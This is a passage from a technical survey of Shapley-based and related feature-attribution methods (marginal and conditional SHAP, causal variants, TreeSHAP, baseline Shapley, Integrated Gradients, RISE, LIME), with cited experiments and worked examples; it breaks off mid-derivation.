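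In addition to making the causal argument, Janzing and colleagues ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion data. Marginal SHAP came closer to the reference scores than conditional SHAP. But their reference score was $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is marginal SHAP for a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional SHAP departs from marginal SHAP and cannot show which explains better.

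### Inputs that do not occur

The drawback of marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and replace the rest with pixels from other digits. The resulting images don't look like any digit. The model never saw such images in training, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and marginal SHAP averages over those outputs.

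In one of their experiments, a model had to detect outliers among 10,000 simulated points with 20 features. In a normal point, all 20 features cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features cluster around the opposite value from the rest. The model detected every outlier, and a correct explanation would give the first five features the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The marginal calculation mixes the features of different points, which creates new outliers, so it compared the real outliers with artificial ones.

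This is stronger evidence than the linear-model experiments, because the right answer comes from how the data were made and not from either formula. However, the model's task is to detect unusual inputs, which is about the worst case for mixing rows.

Frye and colleagues also object that marginal SHAP can give different explanations for models that behave alike. If the two features from the example always match, a model that returns feature 1 gives the same output on every real input as a model that returns feature 2. Marginal SHAP scores the features 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 0.5 for the second, while conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 for both models.

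A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks remained similar.

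Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue the opposite. They warn that if a model does not use a sensitive feature, a nonzero score for it could lead an auditor to believe that it does. The two sides disagree about whether such an audit should determine if the model uses the feature or if its predictions carry the feature's information, perhaps through proxy features.

Covert and colleagues support conditional removal with an argument from probability. If a model outputs the probability of a disease given all the features, its output for a subset should be the probability given only that subset. They prove that, for a given data distribution, conditional removal is the only rule that meets this requirement. Marginal removal meets it if the features are independent. QII and IME each meet it for an altered data distribution in which all features are independent. Covert and colleagues accept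 that conditional removal may give credit to features the model doesn't use, and they suggest other rules for people who want to know how the model calculates its output.

The proof applies to the exact conditional distribution, which is rarely available. A separate distribution has to be estimated for each subset of known features, for example by assuming the data are normally distributed or by training a generative or surrogate model. Errors in these estimates carry over into the scores.

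### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither rule is better in general. They used an example of each to argue that marginal SHAP suits people who want to understand a particular model, and conditional SHAP suits people who use a model to learn about the world.

In the first, a bank refuses loans based on a model, and the applicants want to know what they would have to change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP scores, then followed each ranking, replacing up to ten features one after another with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than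 with the conditional one.

The result follows almost directly from the formula for linear models. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so setting feature $i$ to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the marginal score. The example still shows why an applicant should care about the marginal score, since changing a feature the model ignores cannot change the bank's decision. However, the example assumes that a person can change one feature without changing the others, which may be impossible for features such as income and debt.

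In the second example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP spreads credit across correlated genes, so it is more useful to a biologist when the model's selection among them is more or less arbitrary.

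An Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, worked about as well with marginal SHAP as the Lasso did with conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher interested in the data can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule, at least in the linear case.

Rozenfeld does not accept the compromise. Rozenfeld shows that, for two features, conditional SHAP averages two sets of scores, one that treats feature 1 as a cause of feature 2 and one that treats feature 2 as a cause of feature 1. For the matching features, these are (0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.4), which average to (0.3, 0.2). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. This is a serious fault if one reads the score as an effect. It matters less if one reads the score as information, since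 learning that feature 2 is 1 does make an output of 1 more likely, whichever feature causes the other.

### Adding causal knowledge

Two methods use knowledge of how the features affect one another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps conditional removal but averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders but changes the removal rule, so that $v(S)$ is the expected output after a real-world intervention on the features in $S$. Such an intervention also changes the features that those in $S$ cause, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the program's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unaffected.

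For the model that returns feature 1, at the input (1, 1), the scores for features 1 and 2 are:

| How the features are related | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| something else causes both | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

If feature 2 causes feature 1, both methods give credit to feature 2, which the model ignores, because changing it would change the output through feature 1. If the features have a common cause, changing feature 2 does not affect the output, and the causal scores equal the marginal SHAP scores.

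In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both methods. When causes must join first, a cause gets no credit for its joint effect with a feature that joins later. When features can join in any order, a feature can join before its cause, with a value it might never have had without that cause. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, scores each arrow of the causal graph instead of each feature.

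### When a good predictor points the wrong way

Conditional SHAP can mislead even people who care only about the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has nothing to do with what they ate that morning. The game is the probability of diabetes given the known features, which is also the conditional game for an ideal model.

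$C$ is uninformative about diabetes by itself but highly informative once the glucose is known. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is above 99% if $C$ was 20, a little over 20% if it was 60, and below 0.1% if it was 100, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score when it is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Glucose is a "collider", a variable with two separate causes, and the false association that appears between the causes once its value is known is "collider bias".

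Marginal SHAP has the same problem. A model that predicts diabetes well from both features has to lower its output as $C$ rises, so $C$ also gets a negative score. The score describes the model correctly, but it would mislead a doctor who took it as a fact about diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, observes the feature it is scoring but sets the features that joined earlier by intervention. The contribution of feature $X_j$ to a subset $S$ becomes

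$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

with the usual Shapley weights. A glucose level that someone has set by hand is no evidence of diabetes, so there is nothing for the breakfast to explain, and $C$ scores zero. Knowing $C$ still helps to interpret a real glucose reading, and glucose gets the credit for that. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open statistical path to the outcome in the causal graph always scores zero. The earlier causal Shapley values fail here and still give high carbohydrate a negative score.

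To test the idea more widely, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and compared one feature's weight alone with its weight in the context of a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's weight a lot, while intervening on it left the weight unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible because the systems are linear and have non-normal noise.

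In another simulation, conditional scores made a high body mass index look protective against type 2 diabetes, and cc-Shapley restored the expected sign. Real measurements of eight proteins gave a similar but weaker result. The protein PKC by itself had a slight positive association with the target protein, but its conditional score was mixed or negative, and its cc-Shapley score was slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins, so this result shows only that cc-Shapley agrees better with the simple association than the conditional scores do.

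The method needs a causal graph without hidden common causes, and the form Martin and Haufe tested requires two fitted models for every feature and subset. Its scores also lack the summing property. Because the method treats the scored feature differently from the rest, a subset no longer has a single value, so there is no game in the sense used so far.

### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles quickly, and it offers a choice of two games. Its path-dependent mode uses a third way of filling in features, which relies on the tree itself. To find the value of a subset for one tree:

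1. Start at the top of the tree with a weight of 1.
2. At a split on a known feature, follow the branch that fits the input.
3. At a split on a removed feature, follow both branches and divide the weight in proportion to how many training examples went each way.
4. Multiply the prediction at each leaf by the weight that arrives there, and add up the results.

The values of the separate trees then combine in the same way as their predictions.

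The proportions in step 3 depend only on the features tested higher up the path. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the calculation otherwise assumes independence. As a result, the order of the splits can change the scores. For example, trees A and B both always return feature 1. Tree A splits once, on feature 1. Tree B splits first on feature 2 and then, on both sides, on feature 1.

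Suppose we know only that feature 2 is 1. In tree A, half of the training examples go each way at the split on feature 1, so the value is 0.5. In tree B, the split on feature 2 leads to the side where 90% of the examples have feature 1 equal to 1, so the value is 0.9. The other subsets have the same values in both trees. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore gives features 1 and 2 the marginal scores of 0.5 and 0 in tree A, and the conditional scores of 0.3 and 0.2 in tree B.

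*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but give the same feature path-dependent scores of opposite sign. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent scores can depend on how a tree is built, whereas exact marginal and conditional scores never do. According to Covert and colleagues, the path-dependent rule roughly approximates conditional removal but is not consistent with any distribution of the data.

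Frye and colleagues tested how rough the approximation is. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The forest used ten yes-or-no features, most of them about the use of other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature to these forests agreed with conditional SHAP. Tree SHAP was closer to marginal SHAP, with a higher score for the most predictive feature and somewhat lower scores for the others. They attribute this to the tendency of trees to split on the most predictive features first.

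The interventional mode of TreeSHAP needs a reference dataset. It replaces the removed features with values from each reference row, passes the altered inputs down the tree and averages the predictions, which gives marginal SHAP for that dataset. Trees A and B both get attributions of 0.5 and 0. Sarpong and Commey note that the two modes can give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

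### What the software computes

Olsen and Christensen describe conditional Shapley values as the standard in the field, but the most widely used software, the Python package shap, used marginal removal by default, as Covert and colleagues noted in 2020. Janzing and colleagues reported in November 2019 that the package's tree explainer had switched to the marginal rule they recommended, so SHAP values for the same trees can differ between versions of the package. The R package shapr was developed from work on conditional removal, and Janzing and colleagues used it for the conditional part of their experiments.

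## Choosing a baseline: baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Marginal and conditional SHAP fill in removed features with many different values and average the outputs. A simpler rule takes every replacement value from a single reference input, the baseline $x'$, which gives the game

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}).$$

The Shapley values of this game are baseline Shapley values, and averaging them over baselines drawn from the data gives marginal SHAP. Computing each value of the game takes one run of the model and doesn't require estimating a distribution, but the user has to choose the baseline $x'$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a new baseline changes both the total and how it is divided among the features.

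### Recoding one feature

Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. The prediction being explained is for a man, and the baseline sets every feature to zero. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and women as 1, but −10 if the coding is reversed, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions for everyone.

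In a linear model, the baseline Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, $x_i$ is the feature's value and $x'_i$ is its baseline value. For example, a model might predict 10 less for a man than for a woman of the same height and weight. If sex is coded as 0 for men and 1 for women, its coefficient is 10, and with an all-zeros baseline a man's score for sex is 10 × (0 − 0) = 0. If the coding is reversed, the coefficient is −10, and his score is −10 × (1 − 0) = −10. The scores differ because the all-zeros baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second.

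Baseline Shapley values have a property that Sundararajan and Najmi call affine scale invariance. Shifting or rescaling a feature, as in a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged as long as the baseline goes through the same conversion. The example does not contradict this property, because recoding the data while keeping zero as the baseline changes the comparison.

A mean baseline avoids the problem because recoding a feature shifts its mean to match. If half the people in the data are women, the mean is 0.5 either way, and the man's gender scores −5 under both codings. His height and weight score zero, since both are average. However, the baseline's gender is halfway between male and female, a value that never occurs in the data. Chen and colleagues consider the mean a reasonable choice for linear models but less suitable elsewhere, especially for categories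 with more than two values.

### Features that match the baseline

When a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, adding it to a subset doesn't change the model's input, so its marginal contributions and its score are all zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, even if a network recognises a bird by its black feathers.

Changing the baseline moves this blind spot to other pixels. White pixels score zero under a white baseline, and regions close to the average colour get little credit under a mean baseline. A blurred copy of the image barely differs from the original in smooth areas, so those areas tend to score low. Random noise matches a pixel only by chance, but it fills the removed areas with patterns that photographs rarely contain.

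In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) tried five such baselines on a photograph of a toucan, a bird with both black and nearly white regions. The image classifier gave each baseline a probability below 0.5% of showing a toucan. By that standard all five were neutral, yet each produced a different attribution map.

The word "zero" can be misleading for images, because networks often receive pixel values shifted so that the training data average zero. An all-zeros input is then an image of average colour, and a black image has nonzero values.

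### A similar case as the baseline

Giving a score of zero to features that match the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the applicant's own age and other features the applicant can't change. Those features score zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, turn this idea into a method called pairwise Shapley values. For each input, the method selects one real example, usually a similar one, as the baseline. Their main test used a model of house prices in King County, Washington. Estate agents also value a home by comparing it with similar ones sold recently.

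For one house of 1,360 square feet, marginal SHAP gave floor area a score of about −\$97,000 and conditional SHAP gave it about −\$316,000. Neither score is relative to a specific floor area. When the baseline was a comparable house 430 square feet larger, floor area scored −\$27,000. Traffic noise, which was two units lower than at the comparable house, scored +\$38,000.

The pairwise figure is easier to understand, but it divides only the difference in predicted price between two houses. A feature they share therefore gets zero attribution, even if it accounts for most of the price of both. An unusual house may also have no suitable house to compare it with.

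Xu and colleagues tested the methods by changing only the floor area of 500 houses. Pairwise Shapley values assigned the whole change in predicted price to floor area, while under marginal and conditional SHAP, floor area's score changed by a different amount than the price did. This is weak evidence for the pairwise method. When two inputs differ in only one feature, the other features match the baseline and score zero, so the summing property guarantees that the changed feature receives the whole difference.

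Using similar rather than random pairs of houses made little difference to the average score for floor area. Xu and colleagues converted the scores into dollars per square foot, which averaged about 189 for similar pairs and 191 for random pairs, compared with 95 for an all-zeros baseline and 149 for a mean baseline. The method took 0.08 seconds per explanation, against 1.83 seconds for marginal SHAP with all the training data, but the all-zeros baseline was just as fast, so similarity does not explain the speed.

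### Replacing parts of a flood image

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested how replacement values affect explanations of flood detection. They trained a neural network to label each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background, using images from a set of about 450 that covered eleven floods. To score a patch, they replaced it and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell, on average, across the rest of the area the network had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means the patch counted against it.

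This summary removes one patch at a time and does not use Shapley values. Schlegel and Hänsch kept it fixed and compared five replacements:

- the lowest pixel value in the image channel;
- the mean value of background pixels;
- one random value typical of the patch's surroundings;
- a patch from another image;
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

They also varied the patches, using squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with or without overlap, and patches that followed the contours in the image.

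The choice of replacement clearly changed the maps. Water looks dark in radar images, so replacing a patch of land with the lowest value makes it resemble water, and background generally scored higher than water. Shuffling keeps the pixel values but destroys their arrangement, and gave the highest scores to the water's edge. The other three replacements produced similar maps, because most of what they insert looks like background.

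In scenes dominated by wide rivers, changing the replacement even reversed the signs. Water scored positive and background negative when the replacement was the background mean, and the reverse when it was shuffled pixels. The first map suggests that the network relies on the water, and the second that the water misleads it.

Larger patches also got larger scores because replacing them changes more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score can differ from that of a patch that follows the river's outline.

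Schlegel and Hänsch compared the maps by eye and with histograms of the scores at different distances from the water's edge, so no single number measures how much the maps disagree. They also sorted the scenes into five groups partly by their scores under the background mean, so the sorting itself produces some of the differences between groups under that replacement. It does not explain why two replacements give opposite signs within one group.

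They then checked the maps by deleting patches in order from highest to lowest score and measuring the overlap between predicted and true water, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the lowest-value maps, the overlap stayed near 0.8 through much of the deletion, so the top-ranked patches were not the ones that affected the prediction most. With the background-mean maps, it fell to about 0.3 in the wide-river scenes after 30% of the patches were deleted. The test replaces water with average background, which favours maps that rank water first. No replacement did best in every type of scene.

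### Deleting or masking a word

For text, one can delete a word or replace it with a special mask token. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that deletion often breaks the grammar and makes a language model's answers erratic, so it tries neutral substitute words instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) favours the mask token, arguing that it removes a word's meaning without making the input unusual. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, disagrees because models trained only to predict the next word have never seen a mask token.

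Delaunay tried both deleting and masking words on a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.66 on average, and masking them lowered it by 0.58. When words were ranked randomly, masking had the larger effect, lowering the probability by 0.30 compared with 0.20 for deletion, which suggests that the mask token itself disturbs the model. These figures measure the effect of removing words and do not show how much the attributions would change.

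### From subsets to a path

The second one-step change keeps the baseline and replaces the subsets. Baseline Shapley values switch each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the features together along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the effect of each one on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

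Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input, and the partial derivative is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point. The factor in front makes the score zero for any feature that matches the baseline, so black pixels also score zero under a black baseline.

For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the baseline game has value 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. This is the same game as for the earlier product $x_1x_2$, so the baseline Shapley values are again 1/2 each.

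For Integrated Gradients, both features equal $\alpha$ at every point of the line. The partial derivatives are $x_2^2 = \alpha^2$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, so

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Baseline Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners of the square, where each feature is 0 or 1. The exponent has no effect there, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. For $x_1x_2^k$ with any positive $k$, the Shapley values therefore remain 1/2 each, while Integrated Gradients gives $1/(k+1)$ to $x_1$ and $k/(k+1)$ to $x_2$, or 0.1 and 0.9 when $k = 9$.

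Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treating every step as a separate player and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. One step per feature gives baseline Shapley values, and for smooth functions the result approaches Integrated Gradients as $m$ grows. In the example, two steps per feature give $x_1$ a score of 5/12, which lies between 1/2 and 1/3.

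The two methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the whole photograph, while baseline Shapley values use versions with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the partly blacked-out versions less realistic.

### When the two methods agree

The methods give the same scores for any function that is linear in each feature separately, such as $x_1 + 3x_1x_2x_3$. Measured from the baseline, such a function is a sum of terms of the form

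$$a_T \prod_{i \in T} (x_i - x'_i)$$

where $T$ is a set of features and $a_T$ is a constant. Suppose $T$ has $t$ features. In the baseline game, the term is zero until all $t$ have joined. They play equal roles, so each gets $1/t$ of the term. On the straight line, each difference $x_i - x'_i$ shrinks by the factor $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to one feature leaves $t - 1$ such factors, and

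$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{t-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{t}.$$

Each feature again gets $1/t$ of the term. Both methods are linear, so adding up the terms preserves the agreement.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the methods also agree for additive models, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, as long as each $f_i$ is differentiable. Both methods give feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, however curved $f_i$ is. So the curvature in $x_1x_2^2$ makes the methods disagree only because it is part of an interaction.

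A neural network fitted to an additive function will not reproduce it exactly, so the two methods can differ on the network even if they agree on the function. Feng and colleagues tested this with simulated tables of five and eight features and judged the differences small.

Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values can differ greatly on images. Schut and colleagues compared them on small pictures of clothing, using a close approximation of baseline Shapley values as the reference. They measured relative squared error, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for a blank map. The error of Integrated Gradients stayed above 1.1, so by this measure a blank map would have been closer to the baseline Shapley values.

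### Shared and separate axioms

Schut and colleagues prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy eight axioms already known to hold for Integrated Gradients:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs get identical scores. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. |
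| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. |
| Symmetry | Features that play the same role in the model, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, score the same. |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no score is negative. |
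| Affine scale invariance | Shifting or rescaling a feature, in the baseline too, leaves the scores unchanged. |

Demand monotonicity is one of two further axioms that separate the methods. If raising a feature never lowers the output, the axiom requires that raising that feature's value, with the others fixed, never lowers its score. Baseline Shapley values satisfy it, but Integrated Gradients does not. For example, let $f$ be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0). At (0.9, 1), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full output of 0.9, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At (5, 1), it gives $x_2$ the full output of 1 and $x_1$ nothing, so raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 5 lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.

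Baseline Shapley values split the output equally at both points, so the score of $x_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at (5, 1) but report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. That must be a mistake, because the game's value is 0 until both features have joined and 1 after that, so each feature gets 1/2.

The other axiom, proportionality, applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each feature's score must then be proportional to its value. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley values give 170 and 46, so they fail this axiom.

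Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and one extra axiom, which differs between the two. The choice between them then depends on which extra axiom matters more. Schut and colleagues leave open whether the result for baseline Shapley values extends to the wider class of neural networks they study.

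The two methods also respond differently to recoding a feature. If a dataset stores $z = x_2^2$ in place of $x_2$, the earlier example becomes $x_1z$, and Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 each instead of 1/3 and 2/3. Baseline Shapley values stay the same under any one-to-one recoding that also converts the baseline, because the outputs at the corners don't change. This difference matters for features such as income, which some datasets store as a logarithm.

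### What each method costs

Exact baseline Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the $d$ features, which is impossible for an image. The usual approximation averages over random feature orders, each of which takes $d + 1$ model runs. Integrated Gradients requires one gradient for each point along the line, however many features there are. A gradient takes more computation than a single run, but a few hundred points are often enough.

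Schut and colleagues timed both methods on a standard image classifier with about 150,000 input values. Evaluating one random order of the inputs for baseline Shapley values took 696 seconds, and computing one gradient took 0.02 seconds. At that rate, computing gradients at the 256 points they used for Integrated Gradients would take about five seconds.

The paper's own method, MMBS, lies between baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. It puts the features in random order, divides them into groups, and moves one group at a time along a straight line. Groups of one feature give baseline Shapley values, and a single group of all the features gives Integrated Gradients. With eight groups, one order took 0.23 seconds on the same classifier. On the clothing pictures, eight groups came very close to the baseline Shapley values after 10,000 orders. The quality of the approximation is less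 certain for the larger classifiers, because computing an accurate reference would have taken too long.

Integrated Gradients also needs the model's gradients, which rules out tree ensembles. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the integral misses the jumps. Baseline Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so Feng and colleagues recommend them for tabular data, where tree-based models are common.

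## Summarising the same measurements: Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP can all start from the same measurements, the model's predictions with different sets of features set to a baseline. If they use the same baseline, their exact scores can differ only because they summarise those predictions differently.

### Five rules for one game

Occlusion uses the remove-one rule, $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$. The opposite rule, include-one, adds each feature to the empty set, which gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. Both rules take little compute because they use a single marginal contribution per feature.

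RISE uses many subsets. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image, run the classifier on what remains, and score each pixel by the average output over the images in which that pixel stayed visible:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S) \mid i \in S\bigr]$$

The RISE paper applied its method to a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a standard classifier, also detected a cow. The resulting map showed that the classifier recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow.

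The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all $2^{d-1}$ subsets of the other features:

$$\psi_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it is the probability that a member casts the deciding vote if every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely. It averages marginal contributions, giving every subset the same weight. The Shapley value averages the same contributions but gives each subset size the same total weight.

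The five rules give these scores for the model that outputs 1 when any of three features is on. The last column is for a fourth feature that the model ignores.

| Summary | Each of the three features | Ignored feature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove-one (Occlusion) | 0 | 0 |
| Include-one | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-when-included (RISE) | 1 | 7/8 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 0 |

Occlusion gives each of the three features the same score as a feature the model never uses, because the other two keep the output at 1. Include-one gives each of them full credit, since any one is enough. The Banzhaf value averages the effect of adding feature 1 to each of the four subsets of the other two features. Feature 1 changes the output only when added to the empty subset, so that change gets a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives the same change a weight of 1/3.

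The gap between Shapley and Banzhaf values widens quickly with the number of features. If any one of twenty features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/20 and a Banzhaf value of 1/524,288.

### Why RISE credits an ignored feature

With four features, eight subsets contain the ignored feature. Seven of these also contain at least one useful feature and give an output of 1, so the average output is 7/8. The eight subsets without the ignored feature have the same average. The Banzhaf value is the difference between the two averages, which is 0, while RISE uses only the first average and so gives the ignored feature a score of 7/8.

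If RISE keeps each feature independently with probability one half, its score is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] = \mathbb{E}[v(S)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i(v).$$

The first term is the same for every feature, so RISE ranks features exactly as the Banzhaf value does. The term therefore doesn't affect a heat map that shows only relative importance, but reading 7/8 as an amount of influence would be a mistake.

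Gevaert and Saeys give an example in which the shared term also makes comparisons between games misleading. In a game with three players, player 1 adds exactly 1 to every group it joins and has a mean-when-included score of 4.25. If player 2 then adds 3 more than before to every group it joins, player 1's score rises to 5.75, although player 1 contributes no more than before. Player 1's Banzhaf and Shapley values both stay at 1.

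Petsiuk and colleagues make each RISE mask by drawing a coarse random grid, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. This avoids sharp edges, which might distort the classifier's output, and reduces the number of masks needed. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to be kept or removed together rather than independently, and some are only dimmed, so the link to the Banzhaf values of single pixels is approximate.

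### When the summaries agree

Suppose the features do not interact in the game, so that

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i.$$

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) calls such games "inessential". In these games, feature $i$ adds $\beta_i$ to every subset, so any weighted average of its marginal contributions is also $\beta_i$. Remove-one, include-one, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are all such averages, so they agree. In the earlier rent example, they give 100 for floor area and 50 for the balcony. RISE's summary gives 825 and 800 because it averages predicted rents rather than changes in rent.

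The condition applies to the game, not the model. The rent model is linear, but its error is not additive, so two of these summaries gave different results for the error.

The rules give different results when features interact. Suppose an effect of size 1 appears only when $t$ particular features are all present. Remove-one gives each of these features 1, and include-one gives each 0 if $t > 1$. The Shapley value gives each $1/t$, and the Banzhaf value gives each $1/2^{t-1}$. These two values are equal when $t$ is 1 or 2, so Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in any game whose interactions involve at most two features at a time.

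### One fitting problem behind four summaries

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) fits an additive model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. For text, the features are words. For images, they are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME greys out the removed ones.

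Without any penalty on the coefficients, this amounts to solving

$$\min_{b_0, \dots, b_d} \sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\Bigl(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the weight on subset $S$. Covert and colleagues show that four of the summaries above are solutions to this problem under different weights.

Giving the empty set and each single-feature set a weight of 1, and every other subset a weight of 0, produces include-one. The fit has $d + 1$ values to match and $d + 1$ coefficients, so it is exact, with $b_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $b_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. Weighting only the full set and the subsets that lack one feature produces remove-one in the same way.

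**Banzhaf.** If every subset has a weight of 1, the fitted $b_i$ equals the Banzhaf value of feature $i$. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to $b_0$ is zero, so the errors sum to zero over all subsets. The derivative with respect to $b_i$ is also zero, so the errors sum to zero over the subsets that contain $i$, and therefore also over those that do not. The fitted model therefore has the correct average in each group. Every other feature is present in half of each group, so the two fitted averages differ by exactly $b_i$. The two true averages differ by the Banzhaf value, by definition.

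**Shapley.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the weights that produce Shapley values:

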